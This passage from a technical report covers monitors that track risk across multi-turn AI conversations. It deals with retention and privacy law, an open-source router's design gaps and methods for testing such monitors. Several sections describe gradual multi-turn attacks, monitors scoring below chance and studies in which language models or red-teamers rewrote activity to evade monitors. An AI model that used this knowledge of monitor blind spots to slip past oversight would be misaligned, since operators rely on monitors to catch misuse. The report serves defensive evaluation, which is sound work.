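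OpenAI took a similar approach with Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention evaluate each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions and requires storage that the customer controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal.

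This arrangement suits a customer whose account is being misused by an employee or someone with a stolen password, because the customer also wants to find the misuse. It is less reassuring if the customer is misusing the model, because the customer then stores the evidence. The safety signal would have to be informative enough for the supplier to act without reading the conversations.

The operator should also set separate retention periods for scores and text. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat for breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A score could outlast the text needed to check it by five years. Keeping only the score is less intrusive than keeping the text as well, but it leaves a user who wants to challenge the score with little evidence.

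### Data protection law

In *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives guidance on trust and safety tools that analyse a person's characteristics, behaviour, interests or preferences. The guidance appears to apply to a risk score or safety note that an operator stores under a user's account. The ICO consulted on the guidance from 30 July to 31 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office opened consultation on guidance on profiling tools*.

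The ICO's *How do we demonstrate our compliance with our data protection obligations?* describes this kind of profiling as likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Before using it, an operator has to consider what information it will process, whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and how to reduce the risks. In practice, according to the law firm Wiggin, the operator must carry out a data protection impact assessment before deployment.

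UK law gives health data special protection, and PPC Land reports that this extends to health information that a system infers. A note that a user may be suicidal would very probably count, so the operator would need an additional legal justification, such as safeguarding children and people at risk, and typically a written policy. Safeguarding looks like a natural justification for a short-lived note that improves crisis support, but it would be a poor one for keeping the note for years or using it to choose advertisements.

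UK law also limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A more careful reply probably doesn't have such an effect, but banning somebody from an account they need for work might, which is another reason to have a person review such bans.

### What an open-source router still lacked

vLLM Semantic Router is an open-source program that chooses a model for each request. vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* (2026) describes how it combines signals about the prompt, its context, the user's identity and safety. An operator could use it to send a risky session to a more cautious model, provided it had a session score to act on.

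In July 2026, vLLM Semantic Router had safety classifiers and some session data but no production component that accumulated risk, according to *research: add cumulative multi-turn and per-caller risk scoring* (2026), an entry in the project's public task list. The session data existed only in the running program's memory, so a restart would erase a score kept there. If an operator ran three copies of the router and spread requests among them, each copy might see only a third of the turns.

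The router also lacked a trusted way to identify the caller. Applications often attach a user name to each request, but if the router accepts any name, an attacker can invent a new one for every session and start with a clean record. An attacker could also send harmful requests under someone else's name and give that person a bad record. The developers therefore rule out taking identity from the request text or from arbitrary labels attached to it, and treat building a trusted way to identify callers as separate work that must be finished first.

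The plan rules out storing risk records in the router's existing memory, because that memory is part of the prompt. A user might persuade the model to reveal or rewrite what is stored there. The records would hold typed observations rather than raw conversations, expire after a set time and never become a permanent reputation score.

The developers plan to score single sessions first, without lasting storage. Scoring callers would be optional and would have to wait for a trusted way to identify them and for rules on privacy and retention. The developers still have to specify how quickly risk fades, how much evidence is enough, and whether the router should allow or block a request when the score is unavailable. Before scores affect anyone's answers, they want to run the system silently and report how many sessions it would wrongly flag and how many it would miss.

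## Testing a session monitor

Before a monitor affects anyone's answers, its operator needs to know how many harmful sessions it misses, how many harmless ones it flags and how late it raises alarms. A test can get all three wrong if its harmful and harmless sessions differ in some way unrelated to harm.

### A test procedure

The tester first divides the sessions into three sets: one for training the monitor, one for choosing the threshold and one for the final test. All the turns of a session belong in the same set, because a monitor trained on the first half may simply recognise the second half. Sessions from the same user, attack program or script should also stay together.

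In the final test, each harmful session needs a harmless partner on the same topic and of the same length, to show whether the monitor responds to harm or only to the topic. For the office assistant, a session in which a user locates an employee could be paired with one in which a new manager asks just as many questions about the team's work. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) mentions a collection of paired safe and unsafe dialogues, MTMCS-Bench. Pairs don't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms in ordinary use, so the tester also needs a large random sample of real sessions.

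Two people who haven't seen the monitor's scores should then mark the turn where each harmful session starts to drift. An alarm before that turn shouldn't count as early detection. Otherwise, a monitor that flagged every session at the first turn would score best on speed.

The tester fixes the threshold before opening the final test set, then reports recall, false positives per session and detection delay at that threshold. Two versions of CRA-Net, a small recurrent network by Mishra and colleagues, show why these figures should be reported together. Both versions used thresholds meant to catch 90% of harmful sessions.

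| Version | Harmless sessions flagged | Average turns left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8% | 1.83 |
| Family-adversarial | 29.2% | 3.65 |

The second version looks better on timing alone, but it flagged more than a quarter of the harmless sessions. The timing figures are also hard to interpret because the paper describes them in one passage as the number of turns left before the drift begins and in another as the number left before the session ends.

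A clearer report would give the share of all harmful sessions that the monitor had flagged by the turn when the drift began, by one turn later, by two turns later and so on. Missed sessions stay in the total, so a monitor can't make its delay look shorter by missing the difficult ones. The tester should also report how many alarms came before the first harmful reply.

Scoring each reply separately can hide how many sessions went wrong. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested assistants in 4,000 medical conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. The first reply was unsafe in 26.4% of conversations, the second in 63.0% and the third in 53.1%, but 71.6% contained at least one unsafe reply. A test that judged only the last reply would have passed almost a fifth of the conversations despite an earlier unsafe reply.

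### A perfect score from counting turns

The CoSafe data that Mishra and colleagues used has 1,800 conversations. All 750 gradual attacks have three user messages, and all 1,050 conversations in the comparison group have one. Counting user messages therefore separates the groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 and no false positives.

The researchers' weighted sum scored 0.9999 on the same data, but only 0.083 when they compared the attacks with ordinary chats of the same length. The first result was therefore almost no evidence that the monitor could recognise harm. CoSafe's comparison group also contained many direct attacks, so it wasn't harmless.

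Mishra and colleagues disclosed the problem and based their main claims on other data. Testers can check for similar flaws by scoring the sessions with a measure that can't detect danger, such as the number of turns or words. If such a measure scores well above 0.5, a good result for the monitor may have the same cause.

### How rewording changed the results

Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench to remove the difference in length. A program used templates to assemble 1,200 artificial sessions of eight user messages each. For each of three types of risk (split-up requests, worn-down refusals and collected personal facts), it produced 200 harmful sessions and 200 harmless ones on matching topics. Each record gives the turn where the harmful pattern begins. The researchers used 720 sessions for training, 240 for choosing thresholds and 240 for the final test.

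The split between training and test data kept whole sessions together but didn't separate the templates. The 9,600 user messages contained only 1,197 different texts, and the most common one appeared 200 times. Many sentences in the test sessions had therefore almost certainly appeared in training too.

To find out how much this mattered, they had GPT-4o-mini write eight alternatives for each of the 75 templates and generated the sessions again, which raised the number of different user messages to 3,359. In this test, the ordinary CRA-Net's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829 overall, and from 0.959 to 0.417 on split-up requests alone.

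Mishra and colleagues attribute the drop to the network having memorised the templates. But they retrained it on the reworded sessions before testing it, so the result doesn't show how the original network would have performed on new wording. It might have done even worse. Another version, trained without the step that discourages reliance on session length, improved from 0.881 to 0.931 on the reworded sessions, and memorisation doesn't explain that improvement.

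Some of the change could come from variation between training runs. The reported confidence intervals come from resampling the test sessions, so they don't cover that variation. A stronger test would be to train the network several times on the original wording and evaluate each copy on wording absent from its training data.

### How a score falls below chance

Mishra and colleagues also trained CRA-Net without one type of risk and then tested it on that type. The last two columns use the reworded sessions, and for the last one they also added two more types to the training data.

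| Type left out of training | Trained on two types | Two types, reworded | Four types, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-up requests | 0.447 | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| Worn-down refusals | 1.000 | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Collected personal facts | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.418 |

A monitor that had learned nothing useful would score about 0.5. A score far below that means the monitor has learned a real pattern that is reversed in the new sessions.

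Suppose each harmful session in training mentions six names and each harmless one mentions two. The network learns that more names mean more risk. In the new type, a harmful session collects facts about one fictional person and mentions two names, while its harmless partner discusses Marie Curie and mentions six. Every harmless session then scores higher than every harmful one, so the AUROC is zero.

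Mishra and colleagues give roughly this explanation for the score of 0.000 on collected personal facts. Drift may also have contributed, as with the weighted sum. The score of 0.447 on split-up requests is much closer to guessing, with a 95% interval from 0.394 to 0.500.

Reversing the scores wouldn't fix the monitor. The result for collected personal facts would rise from 0.000 to 1.000, but the result for worn-down refusals would fall from 1.000 to 0.000, and the monitor isn't given a session's type in advance.

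A score of exactly 0.000 or 1.000 also suggests that the test data is more uniform than most real conversations. Each type has 200 harmful and 200 harmless sessions, and such a score means that all 40,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless session came out in the same order.

Training on more types of drift helped, though less than the paper's averages suggest. The average score on types left out of training rose from 0.384 to 0.628, but the 0.628 includes the two added types. On the original three, the average rose to 0.586, and the monitor still scored below chance on split-up requests and collected personal facts. An operator should therefore expect a trained monitor to fail on some kinds of drift missing from its training data.

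### Why fixed transcripts are not enough

Replaying recorded conversations is a fair way to compare monitors because each one gets the same messages. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate simulated control rooms, uses fixed attacks for this reason. It doesn't claim to estimate how each agent would perform against an attacker who adapts.

A replay of a recorded conversation becomes unrealistic once the monitor changes the assistant's response. Suppose an alarm at turn 4 makes the assistant ask why the user wants the answer. The recorded user can't respond, and message 5 still refers to an answer that the assistant no longer gave. A real attacker might invent a reason or start again, and a harmless user might clear up the misunderstanding. A replay can therefore show when the first alarm would come, but not whether it would prevent harm.

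Some tests let a program edit recorded attacks. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a language model had five attempts to rewrite parts of an AI agent's recorded activity after learning why a monitor had flagged it. Between zero and five of every 40 recordings got past two monitors with fixed thresholds. The language model couldn't make the agent act differently, so the real evasion rate could be much higher, and the paper doesn't present these figures as an estimate of it.

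### Tests with users who adapt

In a better test, a language model plays the user. The tester gives it a persona, an aim and some tactics, as Anthropic did in its multi-turn tests of Claude Opus 5. It writes each message after reading the assistant's latest reply and any notice from the system. The simulated user shouldn't see the risk score unless real users can.

The tester should run each persona several times with the monitor active and several times with it only recording scores, allowing the same number of messages and new sessions in both conditions. If simulated attackers in a hypothetical test get harmful help in 60 of 100 attempts without the active monitor and 15 of 100 with it, the monitor prevents three quarters of the successes. The tester can then allow five new sessions per attempt. If successes with the active monitor rise from 15 to 50, it mostly delays attackers.

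Harmless personas should go through the same test, with a task to finish instead of a harmful aim. People need to check a sample of both kinds of persona, because a simulated nurse may be more patient than a real one or explain herself better.

Published tests of this kind are scarce, and most are narrow. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tested its defence on 30 tasks against an attack designed with knowledge of that defence, and found no systematic loss of safety. The attack followed a fixed script, so the result is only weak evidence of how the defence would handle users who change strategy. Mishra and colleagues describe three ways of modifying attacks to test their monitor but don't report the results.

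In the largest test, reported in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, six people who knew how the monitor worked attacked successive versions of it for two months, making more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions. They exposed two kinds of failure, which the researchers used to improve the monitor. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as it built up within one conversation, so an operator would still need another way to detect drift within a session.

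### Certifying the risk of a conversation

A test of this kind gives a success rate only for the conversations that took place. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) puts statistical limits on the risk across a much larger set of possible conversations. Its method, C3LLM, certifies the assistant alone, but an operator could use the same calculation for an assistant with a monitor.

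C3LLM starts from a harmful request in a standard test set. Other language models write milder questions on related subjects, and C3LLM keeps 100 of them for each request. The researchers link two questions if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is between 0.4 and 0.8, so linked questions are related but not near-copies.

A conversation is a sequence of five of these questions, drawn at random by one of four methods:

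- Choose each question independently, with a 20% chance of adding a known jailbreak text.
- Move from one question to a linked one.
- Do the same, but end close to the harmful request.
- Let the choice of the next question depend on whether the assistant refused the last one.

Each method gives every possible conversation a definite probability. The unknown quantity is $p$, the probability that a conversation drawn this way leads to a catastrophic reply. For each request and method, the researchers ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and counted the $x$ conversations that led to catastrophic ones. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives a lower limit $p_L$ and an upper limit $p_U$:

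$$\Pr(X \geq x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \leq x \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

Here $X$ is the number of catastrophic conversations that 50 random draws would produce. The lower limit is the risk at which a count of $x$ or more would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the risk at which a count of $x$ or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. The two limits form a 95% confidence interval. If $x = 0$, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit solves $(1 - p_U)^{50} = 0.025$, which gives 7.1%.

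The study covered 28 chemical and biological requests and 40 cybercrime requests. The table gives each model's median interval for whichever sampling method produced the highest risk.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55–82% | 72–94% |
| Mistral Large | 55–82% | 65–89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21–49% | 43–72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10–34% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–11% | 20–47% |
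| Nova Premier | 1–17% | 0.1–11% |

These figures differ widely between models and between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, did well on chemical and biological requests but much worse on cybercrime. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures don't describe current models.

Wang and colleagues argue that tests with fixed question sequences can greatly underestimate risk, but their evidence supports this for a minority of cases. Across 160 combinations of cybercrime request and sampling method, the lower limit exceeded the rate from fixed five-question sequences by more than five percentage points in at most 38 combinations for any model, and in none for Nova Premier.

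### What the certificate leaves out

The limits apply only to the chosen distribution. All the questions were written in advance around harmful requests, so the limits don't measure the risk to an ordinary user. They don't measure the worst case either, because even the fourth sampling method reacts only to refusals, while a person can use everything in the assistant's reply. The risk from a more skilful attacker or a conversation of fifty turns could therefore be high even when the upper limit is low.

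The interval also depends on GPT-4o's verdicts being correct. If GPT-4o labels harmless replies catastrophic, or catastrophic replies harmless, the true risk can lie outside the limits. The table gives medians, so about half of the requests had higher limits than those shown. Each model has 272 intervals (68 requests and four methods), and at 95% confidence up to about 14 of them could exclude the true value by chance.

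To certify a system with a monitor, the operator would count only the catastrophic replies that reached the user. Fifty conversations would usually be too few. The operator would need about 3,700 conversations without a catastrophic reply to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) builds a safety guarantee for a whole conversation from guarantees for single turns. Multiplying the single-turn guarantees gives weak results. If each turn has at least a 99% probability of being safe, the guarantee is about 90% for ten turns and only about 60% for fifty. The paper gets a stronger guarantee by grouping conversations into recognisable modes and calculating the risk within each mode and during moves between modes.

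### The cost to harmless users

Most published tests cover attacks in far more detail than they cover the people a monitor interrupts by mistake. Ordinary short chats are an easy test because they rarely resemble attacks. The harmless sessions should include ones in which a novelist works on a crime story for sixty turns, a nurse asks about overdoses throughout a shift, and a security trainer develops example scam emails. People who do this work should write these sessions or donate real ones.

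If a language model writes the harmless sessions, the simulated users may sound too careful. *SSP-Bench* (2026) instructs its generator to write casual, direct questions, mostly 8 to 15 words long, and to avoid explanations such as "for my thesis". This is good advice because real users seldom justify themselves before anyone has objected. The tester should also keep sessions that another guardrail flags if a person confirms they are harmless.

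A false positive rate counts every mistake equally, whether the monitor adds one clarifying question or locks a conversation after fifty turns of work. The tester should therefore record whether harmless users finish their task, how many replies they lose and how long the assistant stays cautious. Running the same tasks with the monitor off shows how much the monitor contributed to these problems.

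*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that some defences refused safe prompts at very different rates depending on the model and the set of prompts. The study used single prompts, but the rate a vendor reports for one assistant probably won't apply to another in long sessions either.

Testers should report a monitor's results separately for each language. *SpecGuard* (2026) tests its monitor on 10,075 dialogues and gives separate results for Chinese and English. Suppose 95% of an operator's sessions are in English, with a false positive rate of 1%, and the rest are in another language, with a rate of 10%. The overall rate would be only 1.45%, which hides the 10% rate in the second language. Some signals can also fail in a new language. A search for English refusal phrases finds none in Spanish replies, so the measured refusal trend stays flat however often the assistant refuses.

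The same problem can affect people who write in a dialect or a second language, or who use unusual phrasing because of a disability. Comparisons between groups are hard to find, possibly because they need a lot of data. To reliably tell a false positive rate of 1% from one of 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 harmless sessions from each group. Operators often don't know which group a user belongs to and may have good privacy reasons not to ask, so volunteers may be the best source of these sessions.

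### Judging a published claim

Testing a monitor on only a few harmless sessions can make its false-alarm rate look lower than it is. *NEXUS* caught all 95 critical turns in its test and raised no false alarms, but the test had only 25 harmless sessions, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 11%. The checklist below applies to claims from both vendors and laboratories.

| What to ask | Reason for caution |
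|---|---|
| What counts as one case? | The results are per message or per reply, but the product monitors sessions. |
| How many harmless sessions were there, and where did they come from? | There were only a few dozen, a program wrote them all, or a filter removed the difficult ones. |
| Can a trivial score separate the two groups? | The harmful sessions are longer, or the groups come from different sources. |
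| What do the training and test data share? | The same templates, users or attack programs appear in both. |
| When did the tester choose the threshold? | The tester chose it after seeing the test results, or reports only an AUROC. |
| Do recall, false positives and delay refer to the same threshold? | Each figure comes from a different setting, or the average delay leaves out missed sessions. |
| Which kinds of harm were missing from training? | Every kind in the test also appeared in training. |
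| Could the attackers respond to the monitor? | They replayed fixed messages or had only a few attempts. |
| Which assistant, languages and session lengths did the test cover? | They differ from those of the operator's own service. |
| What happened to harmless users after an alarm? | The test stopped at the first flag. |
| How many alarms would be correct at the operator's own rate of harm? | The quoted precision comes from a test that was half harmful. |
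| Who ran the test, and can others repeat it? | The maker tested its own product and released neither the sessions nor the scores. |
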